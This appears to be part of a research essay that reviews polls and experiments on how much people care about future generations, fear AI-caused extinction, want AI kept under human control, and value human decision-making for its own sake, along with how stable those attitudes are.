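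So Cropper's figures exaggerate how little people care about those who live later. Graham's results don't show how strongly people favour later generations. Because the total number of lives saved was always six million, even a slight leaning was enough to decide the answer, and nobody had to accept a lower total. When Graham and colleagues asked about preventing floods instead of deaths, the share who put their own generation first rose to about 30%.

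A more recent British experiment suggests that people prefer earlier benefits, but not overwhelmingly. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people from Prolific to choose between pairs of policies that differed in cost, purpose, delay and number of lives saved. Some participants saw the delay in years, and others saw whether the benefit would come during or after their own lifetime. The second group chose a policy 8 percentage points less often if the benefit would come shortly after their death rather than during their lifetime, and 14 points less often if it would come long after their death.

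Barnfield had expected support for a policy to drop sharply if its benefits would come after people's own lifetimes, which would suggest that they were thinking of themselves. He found little sign of such a drop, and support kept falling as the delay grew. The number of lives saved mattered more than the timing, and people generally preferred a policy that saved many lives later to one that saved few lives soon. Timing still mattered a good deal to participants aged 55 and over, who chose a policy with a 100-year delay 32 percentage points less often than one that would pay off within 10 years.

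### Grandchildren or millennia?

Most people who say they care about future generations are probably thinking of their children, their grandchildren and perhaps a generation or two after that. This is partly a guess, since the European surveys never asked whom people had in mind. But Syropoulos and colleagues suggest the same thing when they explain that conservatives and liberals differ so little on the subject because future generations include people's own descendants, and nearly everyone feels obliged to their family.

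Concern for family can even reduce concern for the future. In Cropper's surveys, people with children under 18 at home put less weight than others on lives saved 25 or more years ahead. Cropper and colleagues thought these parents might care more about protecting their children while the children were young. Such a parent could sincerely agree that we should make sacrifices for future generations, but be thinking of their own children.

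There is very little evidence about more distant generations. Questions that make people trade one life for another mostly stop at about a century, while the Longtermism Beliefs Scale starts at a thousand years and involves no trade-off. The Swedish participants divided resources as far ahead as 2500, but only after the researchers had reminded them of their descendants. An informal survey described in *Older people may place less moral value on the far future* asked how many people's lives would have to improve 500 years from now to matter as much as improving 1,000 lives today. Among those who gave a number, about 26% of people aged 35 and over answered 1,000 or fewer, compared with about 7% of younger people. Some answered "1", which may mean that they cared far more about the distant future than the present, or that they misread the question.

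Perhaps a quarter of people would say that those living a million years from now matter as much as those living a thousand years from now. Some of them may mean it, and people in Coleman's experiment seemed to prefer that humanity last longer, which is weak evidence that others care about such distances too. But no one has shown that more than a small minority would give up anything for people that far away. An individualist can reasonably take the large European majorities as evidence that people want their grandchildren's generation to do well, which is a good reason to prevent extinction this century. Those majorities are almost no evidence that people care about preventing extinction in the year 5000.

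## How many people want AI kept under human control?

People can want AI kept under human control without caring at all about the distant future. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, 49% of American adults expected superhuman AI within five years. On that timeline, losing control of AI could affect them and their children.

The best single figure comes from the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The center interviewed 2,140 American adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats and Republicans gave this answer at similar rates.

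According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), only about half of respondents rated promoting technological innovation as highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. So the eight in ten can't all be people who give top ratings to any worthy aim.

AP-NORC gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, which presumably allows for the weighting that makes the sample match the population. Several online polls of about 2,000 people report a margin of 2.2 points, the figure for a simple random sample, but the smaller margin doesn't make them more accurate.

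All these polls are of Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, whereas an individualist would count everyone's preferences. Few British adults in Elsey and Moss's 2024 survey named AI as a likely cause of extinction, but people who think AI is unlikely to kill everyone may still want it kept under control.

### Is AI a threat to human survival?

The share of Americans who fear that AI could end humanity ranges from about a sixth to nearly three-quarters, depending on the question.

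The highest figure is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, which found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac normally dials random telephone numbers and interviews more than 1,000 people, so its samples are better than those of most online polls.

Two weeks earlier, the polling firm Public First had surveyed 2,064 adults online for *Politico*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, including 17% who called it "almost certain". The share was 70% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among those who voted for Donald Trump.

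The magazine *The Argument* asked 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% said yes.

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
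| Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 38% |
| Public First, September 2026 | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Public First, September 2026 | Almost certain | 17% |

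Events between June and September may explain some of the differences, since leaders of AI companies publicly warned about the dangers shortly before the autumn polls. But the range is nearly as wide within the Public First poll alone, depending only on which answers one counts. The wording "could potentially threaten" also covers very small risks. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of AI killing everyone could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" and also say that extinction isn't likely.

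Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey that the public affairs firm ran for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reached 2,000 adults online through text messages and a panel. Two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely (a chance of 61% or more) to cause "significant harm to humanity" if developed without proper safeguards. Significant harm could be far less than extinction, and a person who expects companies to build proper safeguards could agree without being worried.

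There is also some reason to doubt that Quinnipiac's 73% were thinking about survival in particular. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll, from March 2026, found that 38% were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned about AI in general. Six months later, 38% were also very concerned about human survival. Concern about survival may really be that widespread, but many people who dislike AI may say they are concerned whatever danger the pollster mentions.

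As with other questions about worry, the 25% who told Quinnipiac they were not concerned may think that what they were asked about won't happen. For an individualist, then, even the 73% could be higher or lower than the share who want humanity to survive AI.

### Do people want superintelligence?

Questions about superintelligence come closer to measuring what people want, because they ask whether anyone should build it. Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026 and defined superintelligent AI as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

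People may oppose superintelligence because they expect to lose control of it, but the two percentages don't establish this. If 58% of voters gave one answer and 61% gave the other, as few as 19% may have given both (58 + 61 − 100). Some opponents may have been thinking of their jobs, and others may object to *companies* building superintelligence and be happier with a public laboratory doing it.

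Support for an outright ban seems to be higher still. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters by the polling firm Data for Progress. More than two-thirds agreed with a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new regulator has set safety rules. The proposal defines superintelligence as AI that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down, whereas Bryson Gillette's definition mentions only ability. Since AI that fits the proposal's definition is out of control from the start, anyone who wants human control has a reason to support the ban. The proposal also combines the ban with the pause, so a voter who cared only about the pause might have accepted both.

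Many people might accept very powerful AI if they believed humans could control it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. In the survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch, and majorities across party and age groups said companies should build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control.

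The AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation, so it has an interest in finding public support for it, but its results on regulation are in line with those of pollsters without that interest. When it asked people to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 14% chose no regulation. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

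The alternative offered in a survey question affects the results more than the survey's sponsor does. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on a survey from August 2026, reports that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. That lead is much smaller than the one standards had over no regulation, since few people want no rules and the Rutgers question included a reason to choose minimal regulation.

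### Why a rating of 80% can't show what matters most

In the AP-NORC poll, about as many Americans gave high priority to protecting workers as to keeping AI under human control, though they may not care about the two equally.

A poll that asks whether an aim is "very important" counts how many people care about it above some threshold, but doesn't measure how far above the threshold they are. Suppose people call an aim "very important" if they care about it with a strength above 5. Eight people out of ten care about human control with a strength of 6 and about workers with a strength of 60, and the other two care about neither. Both aims score 80%, although the total strength is 48 for human control and 480 for workers. The poll would give the same result if these strengths were swapped.

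The ratings also don't show how most people rank their priorities. If exactly 80% rated human control highly and 80% rated workers highly, at least 60% must have rated both highly (80 + 80 − 100), and the ratings don't show which of the two those people would give up. At most 20% rated human control highly but not workers, and at most 20% did the reverse. Both figures could be zero, if the same 80% rated both highly.

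Separating "extremely" from "very" important would help a little, because some people presumably chose "extremely" for one aim and "very" for the other. But many would still give both aims the same answer. People also use these words differently, so one person's "very" may mean the same as another's "extremely".

This problem is worst for aims that nearly everyone supports. The AP-NORC ratings are reasonable evidence that more Americans give high priority to human control than to innovation, because the gap is about 30 points. But ratings can miss which of two aims matters more to a person. Fortune reports that Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about the poll, said people relate to the film *Terminator*, in which robots "came back and killed everybody". But his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. Someone like him could easily rate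 both human control and protecting jobs "extremely important", so a survey would have to make him choose between them to learn his priority.

### What do people choose?

Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) describes polling in which voters said whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control. They leaned towards the economy, but the article gives no percentages, so the lean could be slight. It also lists losing jobs as voters' second-biggest worry about AI, just behind whether they can trust and rely on the models.

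This is useful evidence of what people worry about, but weaker evidence of what they want. For example, a voter might think AI has a 50% chance of disrupting the economy and a 2% chance of escaping human control, and consider losing control 20 times as bad. If worry is likelihood multiplied by badness, she worries more about the economy (0.5 × 1 = 0.5) than about control (0.02 × 20 = 0.4). She will answer "the economy", even though she would much rather AI disrupted the economy than escaped human control.

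Many voters seem to think economic harm is likely. In a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April 2026, 56% thought AI would hurt job creation and 21% thought it would help. For privacy, the figures were 63% and 13%. So people may lean towards the economy partly because they expect economic harm to happen. A pollster could control for this by asking which of the two harms people would prevent if one were certain to happen.

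Quinnipiac's comparison has the same weakness. It found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Misuse is easier to imagine, since people have misused earlier technologies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible because a person can worry about both and still worry more about misuse.

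The 52% who fear AI's human users more than the AI itself also make it harder to read the AP-NORC result as simple support for human control. People who misuse an AI that does exactly what they tell it to are fully in control of it. If both polls describe the same public, at least 32% of Americans (80 + 52 − 100) give high priority to human control and yet fear AI's human users more than the AI. They can't want just anyone to be in charge, so presumably they want someone to restrain the people who use AI as well as the AI itself. They probably don't want AI companies to do this, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

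### Would they accept a cost?

Two of Quinnipiac's questions seem to test what people would give up for safety. In the one about safety standards, 86% supported the standards even if they slow development. In the other, 81% said safety was more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14% said the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

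But giving something up shows how strongly people feel only if they wanted to keep it. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, so for most people slower development would be a benefit. Giving up a place at the forefront of innovation isn't much of a sacrifice either for the half of the public who don't consider promoting innovation highly important. These answers show that people put safety above things they value only moderately. They would be much stronger evidence of concern if choosing safety meant paying higher taxes or waiting ten more years for a cancer treatment.

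Public First's poll for *Politico* did mention what people might lose. Respondents could say that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, or that it should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The pause led by only 48% to 31%. This suggests that the majorities of 80% or more would shrink if people had to give up something they wanted. But the mention of benefits may not explain the smaller lead, because a pause is also a more drastic step than safety standards.

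### Almost nobody votes on it

Voters' political priorities suggest that their concern about AI may not be strong. In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely (a quarter of all voters) left AI out of their top two.

If 27% of voters think AI is likely to cause extinction, and 25% think so without listing AI among their top two issues, then only about 2% do both. That is about a third of the 6% who list AI, which isn't much higher than the share among voters in general, though with such small, rounded percentages the true figure could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly a half. Most of the people who care most about AI as a political issue therefore seem to be concerned about something other than extinction.

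Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. This fits the earlier evidence that people who estimate a 5% chance of extinction don't act as though they believe it.

Even so, the 6% is a poor measure of how much people want to keep control of AI. People could name only two issues, so one that everybody ranked third would score zero. Voters also tend to name issues that politicians are arguing about, or that they think a government could do something about. Theusch said he didn't "have anything I can do to control" AI. Someone who feels that way has little reason to make it a voting issue, even if he cares about it a lot.

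In another poll, reported by Gizmodo, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, above abortion, guns and climate change. A low overall rank can be misleading because it can hide a minority of voters who care intensely, as it does for abortion. There may be a similar minority for AI. An individualist would want to know how large it is and how much its members would sacrifice, but average ranks can't show either.

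In the same survey, nearly four in five people were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. This is another hint that jobs are the more pressing worry, but such a widely shared concern doesn't show that people rank job losses above loss of control.

### What do people mean by "control"?

The pollsters did not share one definition of human control, and their questions point in several directions.

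AP-NORC presented human control as one of several aims for the US government. Some people may take it to mean preventing a robot uprising like the one in *Terminator*, while others may take it to mean regulating AI companies or keeping a person in charge of weapons and medical decisions. Some may not distinguish human control from government control, so a libertarian who wants AI to obey its users could rate the aim lower.

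The off switch the AI Policy Institute asked about is more definite, because it is a technical feature and a system either has a working one or doesn't. But it gives control only to whoever can use it. Bryson Gillette asked people to predict how much control humans would keep over superintelligent AI. Someone who answers "little or none" may be horrified by the idea or look forward to it.

The Rutgers survey asked about who makes particular decisions. For example, 34% would let AI assist in hiring as long as it didn't make the final choice. People can hold that view because they think a human manager is fairer or easier to argue with, even if they don't fear AI escaping human control.

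The Foundation for American Innovation treats control mostly as a question about work. Its article covers workers' control over what they do and produce, and reports that young people in focus groups feared AI was moving power from workers to employers. Among business owners and executives, 86% agreed that full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models they use should be a priority for their business. They want control over their suppliers and competitors as much as over the AI. An employer and an employee could therefore both say they want "control over AI" while wanting opposite things.

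AP-NORC's eight in ten may have included people who wanted different kinds of human control. Some may have feared a robot uprising, while others may have wanted a say over their own jobs, or wanted ordinary citizens to decide how companies use AI. If a company's AI always obeyed the chief executive and had a reliable off switch, but had replaced most of the staff, only the first group would have what they wanted.

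## Do people want human control for its own sake?

Some people who call human control "very important" would stop wanting it if they came to believe AI was harmless and worked well. Others would want humans to make the decisions even if an AI would make them just as well. Only the second group wants human control for its own sake, and the polls can't show which group a respondent belongs to.

### Holding the outcome fixed

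Researchers can separate final from instrumental preferences by telling people that an AI and a human would decide equally well, or that the AI would decide better, and then asking who should decide. Suppose the human gets a share *h* of decisions wrong, the AI gets a share *a* wrong, and each wrong decision costs a person *L*. Let *v* be what it is worth to her that a human decides, apart from the results. She will choose the human if

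*v* > (*h* − *a*) × *L*.

If the human and the AI are equally accurate, the right-hand side is zero, and she will prefer the human only if *v* is above zero. A survey can then measure how strong that preference is by making the AI more accurate. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time. If she still chooses a human who is wrong 15% of the time, but not one who is wrong 25% of the time, then she values having a human decide as much as cutting the chance of a wrong decision by 10 to 20 percentage points.

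The test works only if the respondent believes the figures and expects everything else to be equal. A person who thinks human officials are kinder than an AI, or easier to argue with, has an instrumental reason to prefer them even if they make just as many mistakes.

### Who should read a medical scan?

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 American adults whose reading of medical scans they would rely on if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Eighty-one percent chose a combination of AI and a human, 14% chose only a human, and 3% chose only the AI.

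So 95% wanted a human involved, even assuming the AI was better. But a patient who cares only about accuracy also has a good reason to choose both the AI and a doctor. Suppose the AI misses 5% of tumours, a doctor misses 15%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the hospital follows up whenever either detects a tumour, it will miss only 0.75% (5% × 15%), though it will have more false alarms. Respondents weren't told that adding a human would leave the accuracy unchanged, or that it would have any drawbacks.

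Many respondents may also have doubted the premise. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, described the result as a desire for a "second opinion" and attributed it to a lack of trust in AI. In the same poll, 76% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. Asking them to imagine proof is unlikely to change their minds.

The most likely explanation for most of the 81% is that they wanted a second check, since they wanted the AI's reading as well. The 14% turned down the more accurate tool even as an assistant. Some of them may value human judgement for its own sake, but they may just as well be the people who believed the premise least. The people who turned down the tool made up 20% of respondents with household incomes under $50,000 and 8% of those with incomes above $200,000, but this difference doesn't show which explanation is right.

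Respondents also weren't told who would make the final decision if the AI and the human disagreed, so their answers are weak evidence about whether they want human control. It would be better to tell respondents that the AI and a doctor together are no more accurate than the AI alone, that the doctor makes the final diagnosis, and that involving the doctor means waiting another week.

### Bosses, loans and parole

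IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) comes closer to testing whether people want human control for its own sake. It asked 3,010 adults in ten European countries to choose between a flawless AI boss and a human one "who sometimes makes mistakes". Overall, 90.3% chose the human, and at least 84% did in every country.

A second check can't explain this result, because respondents had to choose one boss or the other. Disbelief still could, since nobody has ever met a flawless boss. And a boss does more than make decisions. An employee may want someone who will sympathise when her child is ill, or who won't notice every time she leaves early. (A flawless boss might be the last thing she wants.)

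Quinnipiac asked Americans a similar question without promising that the AI would perform well, and 15% said they would be willing to have an AI program as their direct supervisor. The promise of a flawless AI therefore doesn't seem to have persuaded many Europeans, though a person can be willing to work for an AI and still prefer a human. Either people ignored the promise or mistakes were not their main objection.

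The Rutgers survey, part of the National AI Opinion Monitor, covered decisions with higher stakes. Between 5 July and 1 August 2026, the researchers asked 5,154 American adults from online volunteer panels about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on any of these without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, thought AI should have no part in it.

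Katherine Ognyanova, one of the report's authors, said that people are fairly comfortable with AI playing a part as long as a human has the last word. That fits the 34% who would let AI assist with hiring and the 26% who would let it assist with parole, but about half of respondents would keep AI out entirely. They must object to something besides AI having the last word, since they reject it even as an assistant. Respondents weren't told how accurate the AI would be, and many of those who reject it may expect it to be bad at the job.

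### What job seekers would trade for a human

The most careful test so far comes from Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They recruited 1,919 American job seekers from Prolific, showed each of them eight pairs of hiring systems, and asked which system in each pair they would rather have judge them.

The researchers randomly and independently varied six features of the systems. One was who decided: the AI alone, a human choosing among applicants the AI had let through, or a human advised by the AI. Another was the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, which was 10%, 20% or 30%. A participant might therefore have to choose between an AI that wrongly rejected 10% and a human-run system that wrongly rejected 30%. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that participants chose a system.

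| Feature | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides, with or after the AI | 27.2 |
| A rejected applicant can have a human look again | 15.6 |
| An applicant can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The employer explains the decision | 12.8 |
| An independent body checks for bias | 6.8 |

Participants valued having a human decide about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. By the earlier formula, *v* is equivalent to roughly a 20% chance of a wrongful rejection. This is only a rough guide because the effects are averages, and a minority who care a great deal can produce the same average as a majority who care a little.

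People's preference for human involvement did not grow as the AI made more mistakes, which suggests that they wanted a human for more than catching errors. Human involvement raised the chance that people chose a system by 28.5 percentage points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%.

The right to have a human review the decision is an even clearer case. If its only value were that it reverses a fixed share of wrongful rejections, it would be worth three times as much at a 30% error rate as at 10%. Since it was worth 15.6 points on average, its value should have risen from about 8 points to about 23. Wang and colleagues found almost no change, and their results make a rise of even 3 points unlikely.

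Participants also barely distinguished between the two kinds of human involvement. A human who sees every application, rather than only those the AI let through, can rescue a good candidate the AI would have rejected. Yet participants preferred this arrangement by only 3 points, and no more strongly when errors were common. They may have wanted a human for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Or they may have looked for the word "human" without reading the rest, though 92% noticed that the error rate varied.

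The results could still have instrumental explanations. An applicant with an unusual career may think that a human would see her strengths and give her a better chance, even if the average error rate is the same. Wang and colleagues also point out that participants may have doubted that a second look would help at an employer whose system made so many mistakes, which would keep them from valuing it more. They conclude only that the results are consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake.

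Participants also did not have to give up a real job to have a human make the decision. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. Many of them evidently dislike AI hiring, but not enough to avoid those employers.

### Paying to keep a decision

Economists have used real money to test whether people value making a decision apart from what it earns them. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) paired participants in a game. One player, the principal, could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand both choices to the other player, the agent. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the decision. At that level, keeping the decision and giving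 it up should have been equally attractive to her.

The researchers then turned the two options into ordinary lotteries with the same chances and prizes, and measured what guaranteed sum of money each was worth to her. The lotteries involved no decision, so a principal who cared only about the money should have valued them equally. On average, the lottery that matched handing over the decision was worth about 17% more than the one that matched keeping it. A principal who could earn the equivalent of £100 by keeping the decision typically kept it until giving it up was worth about £117. A large majority of participants put some value on deciding for themselves, beyond the money it could earn them.

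This is good evidence that people can want control for its own sake, and hypothetical bias can't explain it. But the agent was a human, not an AI. The principals were also keeping a decision for themselves, whereas a job applicant doesn't make the hiring decision whether a human or an AI judges her.

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) suggests that this difference is important. Its experiments in France and Japan compared three possible motives for valuing control: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries put a significant value on control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. A person who wants to rely on herself has no obvious reason to prefer a human loan officer to an AI, since she relies on someone or something else either way.

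People also like to control an AI they work with. In an experiment from *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), participants played a cooperative game with AI partners. All else being equal, they strongly preferred a partner whose behaviour they could adjust over one whose settings were hidden. They also judged the adjustable partner more effective.

That last finding complicates the fixed-outcome test. If having control makes people believe that the results are better, they may still believe this when a researcher holds the results fixed. Some of what looks like a preference for control for its own sake may come from this belief.

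### People who would rather have the AI

Sizeable minorities say they would trust AI over the people who now govern them. IE University surveyed 2,500 adults in several European countries in January 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports that one in four would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* describes a later survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries. Overall, most respondents liked the idea of replacing some members of parliament with algorithms, but 69% opposed it in the United Kingdom, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany.

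Young people seem especially open to giving up control to AI. In IE University's 2024 survey, 34% of young Europeans said they would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf, according to Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational "AI divide"*. But some of them may have imagined an app that votes as they would have voted, which wouldn't necessarily take away their control.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, finds similar attitudes in its Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys in dozens of countries. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that nearly 38% of 1,052 participants in one round believed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The non-profit's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of respondents trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

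These participants are not typical of the world's population. The ninth round surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, all recruited through Prolific, and 67% were under 35. Trusting a chatbot is also different from wanting its maker to have power. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* found over three rounds that people trusted AI chatbots but not the companies that make them.

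Questions that compare AI with politicians are a poor measure of support for human control in general, because voters who despise their parliament may choose an algorithm just to reject the politicians. In surveys six years apart, the same university found that a quarter of Europeans were ready to let AI make important national decisions, and that nine in ten preferred an error-prone human boss to a flawless AI. People's opinion of politicians probably explains more of that difference than the six-year gap does.

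The Collective Intelligence Project reports that in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, 36.6% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them when asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled. If the same people answered both questions, at least 32.9% (36.6 − 3.7) thought AI could do better than their representatives but didn't choose to have it decide. These people matter for the fixed-outcome test because they already believed something close to its premise, so a researcher wouldn't have to persuade them to accept it.

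Few people (8.4%) wanted another human to decide for them either, while 49.7% wanted an AI to help them understand the issues so that they could decide for themselves. This fits the experiments on self-reliance. Many people who say they want "human control" may mainly want to make their own decisions.

Given a choice in the same round between a longer meeting in person and a quick answer from an AI that applied existing rules, 33% preferred the AI. They would give up even a part in the decision just to save some time, although an AI that applies existing rules has less power than one that makes them.

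*Creative destruction* (2026), a market experiment with real purchases, poses a stronger challenge. Consumers said they would pay 6.8 cents more for games designed by an AI than for games designed by humans when they didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when the researchers made it very clear that no human had been involved in the AI's games. The difference between the two premiums could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives no evidence that consumers prefer human-made products for their own sake.

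This finding is a reason not to assume that people always want a human involved. But a game has no power over the person who plays it, so the same consumer could happily buy a game made by an AI and refuse to let an AI decide whether she gets a loan.

### From one's own case to humanity's future

Wanting a say in one's own case is different from wanting humanity to steer its future. A job applicant who insists on a human interviewer may not mind if an AI sets interest rates. Someone else may be happy to let an AI handle his loan, because it is quick and he can go to another bank, but be appalled at the idea of an AI writing the constitution.

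A desire to run one's own life doesn't easily explain a desire for humans to steer humanity's future. Almost nobody has any noticeable influence over where humanity is heading, and many people feel they have little even locally. In the ninth round of the Global Dialogues, 48.7% said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. If someone who feels this way cares whether humans or an AI steer humanity, she must want humans to do it even though she would have almost no part in it herself.

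The same survey came closest to applying the fixed-outcome test to collective decisions. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% of respondents said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. In every demographic group, at least 45% agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected, while the AI "is not affected at all".

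It is unclear what participants thought they were granting, because accuracy has a clear meaning when a judge decides whether a defendant committed a crime, but not when a legislature decides whether to ban work on Sundays. People could accept that an AI predicts the effects of laws better than any parliament and still expect it to pursue the wrong goals. The explanation about being affected is also ambiguous. It may mean that people have a right to govern themselves, or it may be an instrumental argument that a ruler who doesn't suffer from bad laws will be careless about them. People who say "should never" are making a moral judgement, and they may or may not also have a strong preference.

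*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll that asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as successes. In the poll, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed a future run by AI negatively, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo, who criticizes these visions, interprets the results as a rejection of AI "gone right".

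The poll doesn't show that people want human control for its own sake. It also found that 65% opposed a world without work and 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing. A person who expects AI to make her poor and useless could give all these answers without having any view on who should steer humanity. Teslo suggests that people sense they would lose the leverage that their labour and place in institutions now give them. But people want leverage largely because it protects their other interests, so this too would be mostly an instrumental reason for wanting control. And respondents who reject *living* in such a world may have no preference about who runs it after they die.

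An older survey about humanity's future, the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey*, has similar problems. It accompanied a book on AI and asked whether people wanted superintelligence at all. Its first 14,866 respondents were self-selected, and the question's introduction mentioned both what superintelligence could add to civilisation and the worry that machines "would end up controlling us". Someone could answer no because of the loss of control or for other reasons.

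No study appears to measure directly whether people value human control over humanity's future for its own sake. A researcher could do so by asking participants to choose between two futures, both set two hundred years from now, in which people are equally healthy, happy and safe and humanity lasts equally long. In one, people make the major decisions through their own institutions, while in the other an AI makes them. The researcher would then make life in the AI-run future steadily better until participants switched to it. Someone who still chose the human-run future when people in it would live ten years less would value human control highly, even in a world they will never see.

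## How stable are these attitudes?

Attitudes can be stable in three senses. Individuals may give the same answers when asked again months later. The percentages for the public as a whole may stay the same from year to year, even if many individuals change their answers. And people may keep their answers when a researcher rewords the question or presents a counterargument. An attitude that is stable in one sense may not be stable in another. For example, someone could tell pollsters for ten years that AI is moving too fast, then change their mind after one conversation with an engineer.

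### The same people, four months apart

The best evidence about individuals comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The center interviewed 1,241 members of a probability panel of American adults twice, first in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. For four questions, it calculated a test–retest correlation, which measures how closely the same people's two answers agree, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

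| Question | Test–retest correlation |
|---|---|
| How often they had used AI in the past month | 0.66 |
| AI's expected impact on the US over the next 10 years | 0.64 |
| How much they had heard about AI | 0.56 |
| Support for new data centers in their area | 0.55 |

People's views are probably more stable than these figures suggest. Someone torn between "somewhat negative" and "very negative" might pick one in March and the other in July without having changed her mind. A question's *reliability* is the share of the differences between people's answers that comes from real differences in their views, as opposed to chance errors like hers. If the errors in the two interviews are unrelated, then roughly

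observed correlation = reliability × true stability,

where true stability is the correlation between the views people actually held on the two occasions.

The center doesn't report how reliable its questions are. If the question about AI's impact has a reliability of 0.8, true stability is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. If its reliability is 0.7, true stability is 0.64/0.7, or about 0.9. If views kept changing at the same rate for two years, or six four-month periods, true stability would fall to about 0.26 (0.8⁶) in the first case and nearly 0.6 in the second.

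A third interview could help settle which explanation is right. If the first and third answers also had a correlation of 0.64, people's views would not have changed, and error would explain every difference. If that correlation were only 0.51 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), it would fit a reliability of 0.8 and some real change in views. Converse had three interviews, so he could tell random answers from gradual changes of mind.

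The same 0.64 could come from a public in which 64% have completely fixed views and the other 36% answer at random, as long as both groups' answers have the same average and spread. That would matter a great deal to an individualist, because more than a third of people would have no view to count. The center's figure also leaves out 152 of the 1,241 people, presumably because they were unsure in at least one interview. They are the most likely to have no settled view, so leaving them out probably makes the public's views look more stable than they are.

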